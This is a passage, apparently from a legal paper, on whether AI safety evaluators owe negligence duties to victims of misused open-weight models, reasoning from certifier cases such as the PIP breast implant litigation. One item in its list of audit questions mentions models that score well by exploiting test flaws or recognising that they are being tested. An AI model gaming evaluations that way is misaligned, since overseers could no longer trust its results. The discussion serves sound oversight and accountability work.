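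Both judges treated physical harm separately. Cardozo noted that a manufacturer who carelessly makes a dangerous article can be liable to strangers, because it has released a physical force, whereas an auditor has released only words. Lord Bridge endorsed a 1951 opinion by Lord Justice Denning, who assumed that an inspector who carelessly passed a dangerous lift would be liable to the people it injured. An AI evaluator also produces only words, but those words can expose people to physical danger, as a lift inspector's can.

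The American rule that fits this situation best is section 324A of the Restatement. It applies to anyone who provides a service to another, paid or unpaid, that he should recognise as necessary to protect third persons or their property. If he fails to take reasonable care and a third person suffers physical harm as a result, he is liable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- his carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
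- he had taken on a duty that his client owed to the third person; or
- the harm occurred because his client or the third person relied on his work.

The injured person does not need a contract with the certifier, and may never have heard of it.

#### The fire extinguisher

In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a colleague's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. He sued the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a nonprofit testing organization that had listed the extinguisher as meeting its standards. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the United States District Court in Delaware had to predict how Virginia's courts would treat the claim against UL. Judge Steel found no earlier decision, in Virginia or elsewhere, on a testing company's liability.

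UL argued that it only tested products against its standards and listed those that passed, and did not approve designs. The judge called this "straining at words", because a listing implied approval. Listings also mattered under the county's fire code, which required apartment buildings to have suitable extinguishers and allowed the official who specified them to accept any type that UL had listed.

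The judge thought Virginia would probably adopt section 324A and refused to dismiss the claim before trial. UL would have to pay if Hempstead proved that it had carelessly approved a dangerous design and that he was hurt as a result. UL denied carelessness and blamed the manufacturer for departing from the design, so the ruling established only that a duty could exist.

The opinion is weakest in its treatment of risk. Judge Steel held that a careless approval "obviously" increased the danger to Hempstead, compared with what he would have faced if UL had been careful. By that measure, nearly every careless inspection increases risk. Some later American courts have instead compared the danger with what it would have been without any inspection. Under that comparison, an inspector who overlooks an existing defect has only failed to reduce the risk, and the claimant has to rely on one of the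 other two conditions.

#### The slippery shoes

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California appeal court allowed a claim against a certifier by someone who had relied on its approval. Hanberry was severely injured when she slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine whose publisher, Hearst, told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". Hanberry said that she bought the shoes because of the seal, and that Hearst had either not tested them or tested them carelessly.

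The court held that, if this was true, Hearst owed her a duty of ordinary care. Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, to persuade people like her to buy them. Calling "good ones" a mere opinion was no defense, because Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner with special knowledge. But the court rejected strict liability. Hearst had at most claimed to examine samples, so it should not be liable for one pair with a manufacturing defect. An AI evaluator could make a similar argument if it tested one version of a model and the developer released another.

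The court also relied on section 311 of the Restatement, which may help victims of a misused AI model more than the main holding does. Under that section, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm that results when the recipient reasonably acts on it, including harm to third persons whom the speaker should expect the action to endanger. The developer could be the recipient, and releasing the model could be the action. The evaluator would reply that a developer cannot reasonably rely on a single outside report when it knows its own model far better than any outsider.

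California's courts have not extended *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* very far. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), another appeal court described it as the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. The court easily distinguished *Hanberry* and ruled for the magazine. *Walters* may not help an evaluator that issues its own certificate much, because such an evaluator looks more like Hearst than like an ordinary publisher of advertisements.

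#### The ship that sank

The most important contrary decision concerned a classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies that they meet its standards. In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship sailing from South America to Italy, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, but the shipowners objected to the expense. After some temporary welding, the surveyor changed his mind and let the ship continue. It sank a week later with cargo worth more than $6 million. The shipowners paid the cargo owners about $500,000, the legal limit on their liability, and the cargo owners sued NKK for the remaining sum of roughly $5.7 million.

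For the purpose of the appeal, the parties agreed that the surveyor had been careless, that his carelessness had caused the loss, and that the loss was foreseeable physical damage. The House of Lords nevertheless held in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), by four votes to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty. The judges drew on Lord Bridge's three requirements from the Fidelity case, which are that the damage must be foreseeable, the parties' relationship must be close enough ("proximity"), and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Later British courts have warned against treating these as a universal test and prefer to reason from the nearest decided case, which for an AI evaluator could well be *Marc Rich*.

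Lord Steyn, for the majority, was willing to assume proximity. He rested his decision on fairness, for several reasons:

- **The existing bargain.** Shipowners and cargo owners traded under international rules that capped the shipowners' liability, and both bought insurance on that basis. If cargo owners could sue NKK without a cap, NKK would pass the cost to the shipowners, who would lose the benefit of the bargain.
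- **The society's public role.** NKK was a nonprofit that existed to protect lives and ships, and did work that governments would otherwise have to do. Lord Steyn feared that the threat of lawsuits would make societies defensive.
- **Practical effects.** NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. Its liability would add another layer of insurance and another party to disputes, and societies might refuse to inspect the ships that most needed it.

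He also gave some weight to how indirect the harm was. If the surveyor had dropped a lighted cigarette into a hold full of combustible cargo, the case for a duty might have been strong. But the shipowners were mainly responsible for the ship's condition, and NKK's role was secondary.

Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought the surveyor was in the same position as a repairer who carelessly left the ship unsafe. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the voyage, but in practice the ship would not have sailed without his approval. Lord Lloyd pointed out that hospitals are charities too and still owe duties of care. Nobody had produced evidence of what insurance would cost, and he was sceptical of an NKK executive's doubts that the society could survive such claims. He thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives were at risk, and NKK's own lawyer was inclined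 to agree. The majority did not decide that point.

### The patients' claim and the hospital's

In the hypothetical case, the injured patients have a better claim than the cargo owners did. They resemble the crew of the *Nicholas H*, and they had no agreement with the developer that a claim against the evaluator would disrupt. An evaluator that charged $2 million would also find it harder than NKK to present itself as a public service, although a nonprofit such as Transluce could make that argument. The Delaware court knew UL was a nonprofit and Hempstead was also suing the manufacturer, but it did not treat either fact as a reason to deny a duty.

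Under section 324A, the evaluator could hardly deny that testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack is meant to protect outsiders. The patients would then have to meet one of the three conditions. On Judge Steel's comparison, the missing test increased the risk to them, which is enough. On the stricter comparison, they would have to show that the developer would not have released the model without a clearance. They could also argue that the developer owed the public a duty to test its model and handed that task to the evaluator, but this would be difficult if the evaluator only supplied a second opinion on the developer's own tests. Otherwise, the patients would try to prove reliance, for example with an email in which the developer's managers cancelled an internal test because the evaluator was covering the subject. The developer's reliance is enough, even if the patients themselves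 did not rely on the evaluator.

The evaluator's best reply is probably Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability. NKK's surveyor knew which ship he was inspecting and that it was fully loaded. UL could at least foresee that its mistake would hurt people near a fire extinguisher. But a criminal can use an open-weight model to attack anyone with a computer, anywhere, for years. The patients would answer that manufacturers of dangerous products already owe duties to strangers they cannot identify, and that someone who offers to check such a product for danger should expect the same. That answer seems right where the evaluator agreed to look for the danger that later caused the harm. Courts are more hesitant to find a duty, however, when a criminal does the actual harm, which also complicates causation.

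The hospital's own claim is weaker. If the attack destroyed machines, section 324A covers that as property damage. Courts have disagreed about whether deleting or locking data counts as physical damage, and income that the hospital loses without any damage to its property is financial loss. A clinic that only rented time on the hospital's computers would have an even weaker claim in England. Lord Bridge restated an old rule that someone with only a contractual right to use a thing cannot claim for lost profits when a wrongdoer damages it.

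A law that protects the developer could also weaken the claim against the evaluator. If a legislature had capped the developer's liability, the evaluator could cite Lord Steyn and argue that the victims were suing it to get around the cap. This argument is less convincing against patients than against cargo owners, who had accepted the shipping rules and could insure against the shortfall. Still, legislators have reason to state whether a developer's protection is meant to affect claims against anyone else.

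### Public certificates and confidential reports

Publishing a report can make an evaluator less likely to owe a duty to people who lose money by relying on it. Under Lord Bridge's approach, an evaluator that gives its client a confidential report, knowing that the client will show it to a particular lender, may owe that lender a duty. If it publishes the same report, it probably owes no duty to the thousands of people who might rely on it for their own purposes. Section 552 usually leads to a similar result, but it makes an exception for those under a public duty to provide information, who can be liable to everyone in the class the duty was meant to protect. An evaluator whose summary must be published by law, as New York's bill would require, might come within that exception.

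For physical injury, publicity matters most when the victim used the product. If a hospital installed an AI system because of its public safety certificate and the system then harmed patients, the hospital could argue that the evaluator had lent its reputation to the product, as Hearst did. Publicity does little to help people whom a criminal attacks with the model, since they did not act on the certificate. Their claim is also not much weaker if the report was confidential, because they can still rely on the developer's response to it, though a confidential report may be harder for them to discover.

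### Required and optional clearances

A duty under section 324A is much easier to establish when clearance is mandatory. If the law forbids release without the evaluator's approval, a careless approval allows the release of a dangerous model that would otherwise have been withheld, which increases the risk even on the stricter comparison. If the evaluation was optional and the developer would have released the model anyway, the evaluator only failed to reduce an existing risk, and the victims would need to prove reliance or a delegated duty.

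Many optional evaluations will fall between these extremes. Langenbucher expects that the law will rarely require AI audits and that market expectations will create most of the demand. Lord Steyn similarly described shipowners as under "irresistible commercial pressure" to have their ships classified, because they needed classification to get affordable insurance and sensible customers. If insurers and large customers came to insist on an AI certificate in the same way, a court could treat it as mandatory in practice, and Lord Lloyd's point about the surveyor's control over the voyage would apply to the evaluator.

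A law requiring the evaluation does not guarantee that the evaluator owes a duty to the injured person in every country. In England, an evaluator that performs a task the state has assigned to it could argue that, like NKK, it serves the public and so owes no duty to the victims. It is uncertain how far a court would accept that argument, because the House of Lords expressly did not consider NKK's statutory work. In Germany, the victims could try to rely on the evaluator's contract with the developer, because German law sometimes extends a contract's protection to outsiders. But Winau, Kaiser and colleagues explain in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems* that Germany's highest civil court rejected that argument in the PIP breast implant litigation. The court reasoned that the manufacturer had hired the certifier to gain access to the market and had no interest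 in extending the contract's protection to patients.

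## Judge whether the evaluation was careful enough: the PIP breast implant cases

If the evaluator owed the victims a duty, the victims must next prove that it took less care than a reasonable evaluator would have. The fullest argument over how thoroughly a certifier must inspect a manufacturer arose from the PIP breast implant fraud. French and German courts considered the same certifier's visits to the same manufacturer. The French courts, after some wavering, found the certifier careless, and the German courts did not.

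### The fraud and the visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold silicone breast implants around the world. It hired the German certification group TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Under a 1993 EU directive on medical devices, PIP could not sell the implants in Europe without a notified body's approval, so TÜV's certificates were clearances.

According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the design of PIP's silicone implants. The design specified a gel from the American manufacturer Nusil, but since October 2002 PIP had been filling many of its implants with an unapproved gel made from industrial silicone.

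TÜV's auditors examined PIP's procedures and paperwork but never tested an implant. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), Germany's Federal Court of Justice lists eight visits between November 1998 and March 2006 that both sides agreed took place. TÜV told the French courts that it had carried out thirteen audits, one every eleven and a half months on average. It announced its visits in advance, and before each one PIP's staff switched production back to Nusil's approved gel, hid the other gel, and prepared documents that mentioned only Nusil's.

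Inspectors from the French health products agency exposed the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have them removed as a precaution. French courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The reinsurer Gen Re estimates that there are more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide. PIP had no money left and its insurer went to court to annul its policies, so thousands of women sued TÜV.

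### What the purchase records would have shown

PIP's staff deleted purchases of the industrial gel from the company's computerised records but left the entries for Nusil's gel. According to the criminal investigation, PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain Nusil gel. TÜV's auditors visited in November 2004 and checked the purchasing department.

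An auditor who compared the two figures would have had to ask what was inside the implants. The French courts added that asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the answer.

TÜV replied that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought seven other silicone gels from Nusil and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders, and compare the result with the output of one product. TÜV said that nobody would do this unless they already suspected something. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other manufacturers' until late 2009. These points are less convincing for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel, after two years of falling purchases, than they would be if it had bought somewhat too little.

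### The first French rulings

In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV and its French sister company liable to PIP's distributors and to the women. It awarded about 1,700 women a first instalment of €3,400 each, until doctors could assess their cases. A further ruling in January 2014 kept the award in force, and TÜV had to pay €5.8 million, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

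On 2 July 2015, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision. It found that TÜV had met its obligations as a certifier and that the claimants had proved no fault. It also rejected the distributors' claim for €28 million and told the women to repay what they had received.

### The European court's answer

Meanwhile, a German patient, Ms Schmitt, was suing TÜV in Germany for at least €40,000. A surgeon had given her PIP implants in December 2008, and she had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that anyone who inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have seen that it was using the wrong silicone. She lost twice and then appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof.

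The German judges thought that TÜV could be liable only if it had broken a contractual duty or a law meant to protect patients, so they asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. The court ruled on 16 February 2017, in case C-219/15, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there were indications that a device might not comply with the directive, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

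The EU court also held that a notified body acts to protect the devices' final recipients, but that this does not by itself give them a right to damages. National law determines when a careless notified body has to pay, as long as it treats such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible to win.

The ruling gave national courts a two-part standard of care. A notified body had to carry out certain routine checks in every case and investigate further once it saw a warning sign. The EU court did not decide whether TÜV had seen one.

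### Germany finds no breach

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Ms Schmitt's appeal on 22 June 2017. TÜV had made regular visits and satisfied itself that PIP was following its approved quality system. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no reason before December 2008 to make unannounced visits, test implants or search PIP's records.

Ms Schmitt's lawyers argued that silicone implants were themselves a warning sign, because they belonged to the highest risk class and a manufacturer could easily switch gels unnoticed. The judges called this an abstract danger. They read the EU ruling as requiring extra checks, even for the riskiest devices, only when something suggested that a particular product was faulty.

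The lawyers also pointed to an American regulator's warning and to a French government report on PIP. The judges refused to consider much of this material because it came too late. Ms Schmitt had filed the French report in the lower court, but her lawyers had not explained what it proved.

Because it found no breach, the court did not need to decide whether German law gave patients a claim. It took up that question on 27 February 2020, when a health insurer sought €50,287.15 for replacement operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that the insurer had no claim under TÜV's contract with PIP. But it also held that the German rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a notified body that carelessly breaks them can be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had dismissed the claim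 without deciding whether TÜV had been careless.

The new opening does not seem to have helped anybody. In November 2023, TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) announced that the last German claim had failed, that German courts had dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also ruled in its favour. TÜV says the German courts agreed unanimously that it fulfilled its duties. That is an overstatement, since at least the Nuremberg court originally considered the question irrelevant, and the announcement omits the 2020 ruling. Still, German patients appear to have recovered nothing from TÜV.

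### France finds fault

Two French rulings, by contrast, went against TÜV. In January 2017, the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to claimants in a second, much larger case involving 20,000 women in 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. In October 2018, the Cour de cassation quashed the 2015 ruling that had cleared TÜV and told the appeal court in Paris to hear that case again. The EU court had referred to necessary steps in general terms, and the Cour de cassation listed them. Given a warning sign, a notified body must examine the devices or the records of raw material purchases, or visit unannounced.

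The appeal courts then disagreed with one another. Versailles ruled for TÜV in January 2021. A month later Aix-en-Provence, which had cleared TÜV in 2015, upheld the second Toulon award. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence says it accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 from women who had not proved that they carried the certified model. Each woman whose claim was accepted was due €3,000 as a first payment for her anxiety, or about €40 million in total.

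The Paris court also found TÜV liable, in May 2021, but only for implants that stayed on the market between September 2006 and April 2010. Besides the missing gel, the court relied on problems that TÜV's auditors had repeatedly found with sterilisation and with the way PIP recorded complaints. The auditors had also been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006. They had played down these findings and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. TÜV pointed out that auditors work from samples and that PIP had corrected each fault they raised. The court held that neither fact excused TÜV for ignoring so many serious and recurring problems.

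They also had concerns about the independence of TÜV's French sister company. Its staff carried out or joined nearly all the audits, and they also managed the commercial relationship with PIP, including the notified body's fee.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation reviewed these decisions and settled the question of fault against TÜV. In the Aix case, it agreed that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit. TÜV had objected to several other warning signs, such as a decision by American regulators that TÜV said it had not been told about, but the court did not need to rely on those signs because the purchase records were enough.

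The Cour de cassation nevertheless set aside the damages. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although PIP did not begin using the other gel until late 2002 and the auditors could not have been expected to notice the mismatch before November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the case to the Lyon court to decide again what TÜV owed.

In a second judgment that day, the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld most of the Paris court's ruling, including payments of €3,000 for anxiety and another €3,000 for the affront of learning about the fraud. Women outside the EU could also claim, because they had trusted the European safety mark. But the Cour de cassation found a contradiction in how the Paris court had treated one distributor. If PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, TÜV had reason to make a surprise visit well before September 2006.

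Some women have won larger sums after individual assessment. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that in early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 of them between €7,000 and €37,000 each, averaging €16,555. It is harder to establish how much TÜV has paid in total and how much the women have been able to keep. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that either side could appeal again after the Lyon court ruled. It is unclear whether that court has set the final amounts.

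### Why the courts disagreed

TÜV's main defence was that PIP had deceived it. French criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud, but this did not protect it from liability in the civil cases. A certifier can be deceived and still have been careless, because part of its job is to detect dishonest manufacturers.

Differences between French and German law only partly explain the different outcomes. French law makes people liable for almost any careless act that causes harm, and lets someone outside a contract sue if a breach of it injured them. German law requires the claimant to fit the case into narrower categories. But the German court decided Ms Schmitt's case on whether TÜV had broken its duties under the directive, and the French courts applied the same directive and the same EU ruling.

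The difference in evidence mattered more. The French judges had findings from a criminal investigation, including figures for gel purchases and interviews in which auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. In Ms Schmitt's case, both sides accepted that TÜV had not regularly inspected PIP's business records, but no court had made findings about the missing gel. She could only assert that the records would have revealed the fraud, and under the EU ruling, TÜV had no duty to inspect the records until something made it suspicious.

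This exposes a weakness in the EU court's test. A notified body did not have to read the records without a warning sign, but the warning sign was in the records. TÜV lost in France partly because its auditors had looked at the purchasing department and failed to react. It would have had a better defence if they had never looked. A rule that holds certifiers liable only for ignoring what they have seen gives them a reason to inspect less.

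### Surprise visits become compulsory

Legislators can remove that incentive by specifying what a certifier must always check, and the EU did so. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every three years. In April 2017, seven weeks after the EU court found no general duty of this kind, the EU adopted a Medical Device Regulation that created one. It required notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. For the highest-risk class, they also had to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials bought or produced matched the quantities in the finished devices. An auditor who made that check at PIP in 2004 would have found the missing gel.

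The new rules did not help women with PIP implants, because courts judged TÜV by the directive in force when it made its visits. The rules do make later claims easier to prove, because a patient no longer needs to point to a warning sign if the notified body never made the required surprise visit.

The AI Act does not fully adopt these lessons. Its procedure for notified bodies provides for periodic audits but does not expressly require surprise ones. A German victim would also have to show that the Act's rules on notified bodies are meant to protect individuals, as the medical device rules are. Winau and colleagues, who studied the 2021 draft, conclude that the PIP rulings do not settle this, because courts must examine the content and purpose of each law separately.

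### What a court would ask an AI evaluator

The judges in the PIP cases could start from a directive, a certified quality system and established auditing standards. A judge in the hypothetical case would have much less guidance. Courts usually fill such gaps with expert evidence about what competent members of the profession do. But so few organizations evaluate the most capable models that the experts on both sides would probably be the defendant's competitors, former colleagues or clients.

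*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed account of good practice so far. It recommends the lowest of its four levels of assurance as a starting point for frontier AI generally. The next level, which involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on what the company says, is its near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The victims' lawyers would present these recommendations as the profession's own view of proper care, and point out that the contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The evaluator's lawyers would reply that the paper calls its vision "deliberately ambitious" and warns that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. A court should probably accept that reply about the paper's goals, because an evaluator isn't negligent merely for falling short of what its profession hopes to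 do in a few years. The evaluator would be harder to defend if it had fallen short of what the paper describes as the best current practice and recommends as a baseline.

Even without an agreed standard, a judge could put a number of questions to the evaluator of an open-weight model:

- **Did it look for the danger that later caused the harm?** Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. A narrower evaluation can still be careful if the report makes its scope plain. A general statement that the model's risks are acceptable invites the question of why the evaluator left one out.
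- **Did it have enough access, and did it choose its own tests?** Developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should define their own measures instead of confirming the company's. If the developer refused something important, a careful evaluator would report the refusal or withhold its clearance.
- **How much did it take on trust?** PIP's paperwork was complete and false. No evaluator can repeat all of a developer's work, but it can repeat a sample of the most important results and compare figures from different sources. The judge would be especially interested in cheap checks that it omitted.
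- **Did it allow for what others would do to the model?** The evaluator could not have tried every possible alteration, but it should be able to explain which kinds it considered, and why it thought they were representative of what people were already doing with similar models.
- **Did it look for signs that the results were misleading?** A model may get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test or by recognising that it is being tested. The evaluator should have examined how the model reached its answers as well as the scores, and followed up anything odd.
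- **Did it disclose the limits of its findings?** Brundage and colleagues recommend that reports state their scope, level of assurance, reasoning and assumptions. A reader should be able to tell what the evaluator did not test and which later changes would make its conclusions unreliable.

Some of these questions fit the EU court's test better than others. Signs of cheating resemble the missing gel, because an evaluator that notices them has a specific reason to investigate. The possibility that somebody will retrain the model looks more like the abstract danger the German court thought insufficient. The evaluator might therefore argue that it had no duty to test for retraining until it saw evidence that this model was unusually easy to misuse.

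That argument should fail for an open-weight model. Ms Schmitt's lawyers were asking TÜV to suspect a manufacturer of fraud without evidence, and most manufacturers are honest. People routinely retrain published models, though, and allowing this is one of the main reasons developers publish the weights. An evaluator that ignores retraining has not assessed the model in the form many people will use, so the routine checks should include testing for it.

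The evaluator of an open-weight model has an easier task than TÜV had in one respect. PIP could show its auditors one product and sell another. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the evaluator can download them without the developer's permission or a surprise visit. It can then compare their digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, with that of the version it tested. A mismatch would show that the clearance was for a different version, though it would not prove fraud, since developers often make late changes. The check takes little time, and an evaluator that skipped it would struggle to explain why. It would be more useful just before release, on a final copy from the developer, when there is still time to act on a mismatch.

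A court would still have to decide these questions if evaluators were accredited. Langenbucher proposes accreditation and independence requirements for AI evaluators, modelled on the rules for notified bodies. TÜV was a notified body, and the directive already required competent and independent staff, but the French courts still found that TÜV's sister company had grown too close to PIP. Langenbucher also proposes that evaluators publish their testing methods and standards. This would help a judge more, because it would create a record of what the profession considered normal at the time.

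### Hindsight and published standards

People who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Evaluators can reasonably fear that a judge who has heard from injured patients will think any test they didn't run was obviously needed. This danger is greater in a field that changes quickly, because a test that every evaluator runs by the time of the trial may have been a research idea when the defendant cleared the model. In the PIP litigation, the Cour de cassation confirmed in 2023 that auditors should have noticed something in November 2004.

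The French rulings give this objection some support. The Aix court made TÜV pay for implants sold about eighteen months before the fraud began, when even a careful evaluator could not have detected it. The Cour de cassation corrected the mistake after two more years of litigation. Even the judges who agreed that TÜV was at fault disagreed about when it should have started to act, with dates ranging from 2001 to 2006.

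But hindsight does not explain the central finding, because the Cour de cassation relied on figures that PIP had recorded at the time, in a department that the auditors had checked. The German judges also knew the outcome, and they still found for TÜV. Courts can limit hindsight by asking what information the evaluator had, or should have had, when it gave its clearance. An evaluator can help its case by recording, before the results come in, which tests it will run, which it has rejected and why. A dated note giving a sensible reason for leaving out a test is much more persuasive than an explanation given after the attack.

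A published standard would offer more protection. If an evaluator could show that it had followed a recognised list of tests, a judge would have less room to invent a stricter one afterwards. English courts generally accept that a professional was careful if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have done the same, unless the practice was illogical. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, which a jury may reject. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. California's SB 813 takes the same general approach to developers' audits.

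TÜV also used this defence, arguing in the French courts that international auditing standards required only periodic visits and sampling unless the auditor knew of a problem. The defence failed because the judges thought TÜV had evidence of a problem. In Germany, where the court found no warning sign, meeting the routine requirements was enough.

The same distinction would work for AI. An evaluator that ran every test in a current standard and saw nothing suspicious should normally be able to defeat a claim that it was careless. It should lose that protection if it ignored a warning sign or claimed more in its report than the tests could support. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator would have almost no defense if the standard listed the test it did not run. If the standard did not list that test, the victims would have to prove that the standard was plainly inadequate when the evaluator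 used it.

Much then depends on who writes the standard. If developers and the evaluators they pay write it, they may leave out whatever is slow or expensive, and the defence would protect them from the consequences. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, whose standards the government would approve. Such a body would have to revise the standard often. The EU took until 2017 to require the check on materials that would have exposed PIP in 2004, and AI evaluators' methods are likely to go out of date much sooner.

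## Establish whether the clearance caused the harm when someone else misused the model

Suppose the victims in the hypothetical case have shown that the evaluator owed them a duty and carelessly left out a test. They must still connect the missing test to the attack in two steps. The first is to show factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without the breach. The second is to show that the harm falls within the scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause and which limits the consequences a careless person must pay for. If a careless taxi driver makes a passenger miss a train and the next train crashes, the driver is a factual cause of the passenger's injuries but is not liable for them.

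The evaluator's mistake led to harm only because a developer then released the model and a criminal used it. This makes causation hard to prove, because the victims have to show what the developer and the criminal would each have done if the evaluator had been careful.

### What a careful test would have changed

Factual causation comes down to three questions:

1. Would a careful test have found the danger?
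2. Would the finding have stopped the release, or changed it enough to matter?
3. Would the criminal then have lacked another model that was equally useful?

The victims' case depends on three things: that a careful test would have found the danger, that the developer would then have held the model back, and that the criminal would then have had no equally useful alternative. If the chances of these were 60, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the previous ones had happened, the chance that care would have prevented the attack would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 percent.

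Courts usually require claimants to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. A 12 percent chance falls below that standard, so the victims' claim would fail and the evaluator would pay nothing towards the $500 million of harm. If the court could compensate victims for a lost chance, it would treat their loss as the 12 percent chance of escaping the attack. The evaluator would owe 12 percent of $500 million, or $60 million.

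These probabilities are invented, but changing them shows which facts matter most:

| Situation | Test finds the danger | Finding stops the release | No equal alternative | Chance that care would have prevented the harm | Damages on the balance of probabilities | Damages for a lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | None | $60 million |
| An adverse finding legally blocks release | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.24 | None | $120 million |
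| Comparable open models already exist | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.006 | None | $3 million |
| Obvious danger, legal block, no close rival | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | $500 million | $405 million |

A legal block doubles the lost-chance award, but the victims still lose under the ordinary rule. To win with a 60 percent chance of detection, they would also need to show a better than 83 percent chance that the criminal had no equal alternative. If comparable open models were already available, almost nothing the evaluator did could have changed the outcome.

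A jury might not multiply the three probabilities. If the answer to each question is 70 percent likely to be yes, a juror who takes the questions one at a time will say yes to all three, although the combined chance is only 34 percent. The evaluator's lawyers would therefore want the judge to ask the jury about causation in a single question.

#### Finding evidence for the three answers

For an open-weight model, the chance of detection is the easiest of the three to investigate, because the weights are still available and experts can run the missing test on the same model. They would have to use methods available when the model was cleared, since a better technique developed later would make the danger look easier to find than it was.

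Victims would find it harder to prove what the developer would have done. A written promise not to release a model above some threshold would help them, as would evidence that the developer had delayed earlier models after bad results. Testimony from its managers deserves less weight, because a developer that is also being sued has good reason to say it would have listened. In product cases, some American courts presume that people would have heeded a proper warning unless the defendant proves otherwise. If a court extended that presumption to developers, the second probability would start at 1. The FRONTIER Act would also raise that probability, because an evaluator's referral could lead the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model, though the referral would not guarantee a suspension.

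The criminal's alternatives are the models available on the date of the attack, six months after release. These may include models that other developers published after the evaluator signed its report. A weaker alternative would reduce the damages but not eliminate them. If the criminal could have done only $200 million of harm with the next best model, the clearance contributed at most the other $300 million of the $500 million total.

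This part of the defence seems unattractive if two evaluators each carelessly clear a dangerous model and a criminal who could have used either picks one. The evaluator of that model would say that its mistake made no difference because the other model was available. Courts sometimes relax the usual test of causation when there are multiple causes, for example when two separate fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone. The victims could ask for similar treatment. But the criminal used only one model, and courts might hesitate to extend the exception to an evaluator that merely failed to prevent an attack. The victims' argument is also weaker if the other model reached the market without anyone being careless.

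### Which courts pay for a lost chance

Under the ordinary rule, an evaluator is never liable if its carelessness is always unlikely to be decisive. In a hundred attacks like the hypothetical one, its carelessness would be decisive in about twelve, but it would pay for none. A lost-chance rule would make it pay the right total, which gives it a better reason to be careful. But the money would go to all hundred groups of victims, most of whom would have suffered the same harm anyway, and the award would depend on percentages nobody can measure well.

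French courts accept the idea most readily. They compensate the loss of a real chance in many kinds of case, including claims against doctors and lawyers, and the Cour de cassation has allowed recovery for a small chance. Brazilian courts also recognise the idea. In 2005 the Superior Court of Justice awarded a quarter of the extra prize money to a quiz-show contestant who had declined to answer a defective final question with four options.

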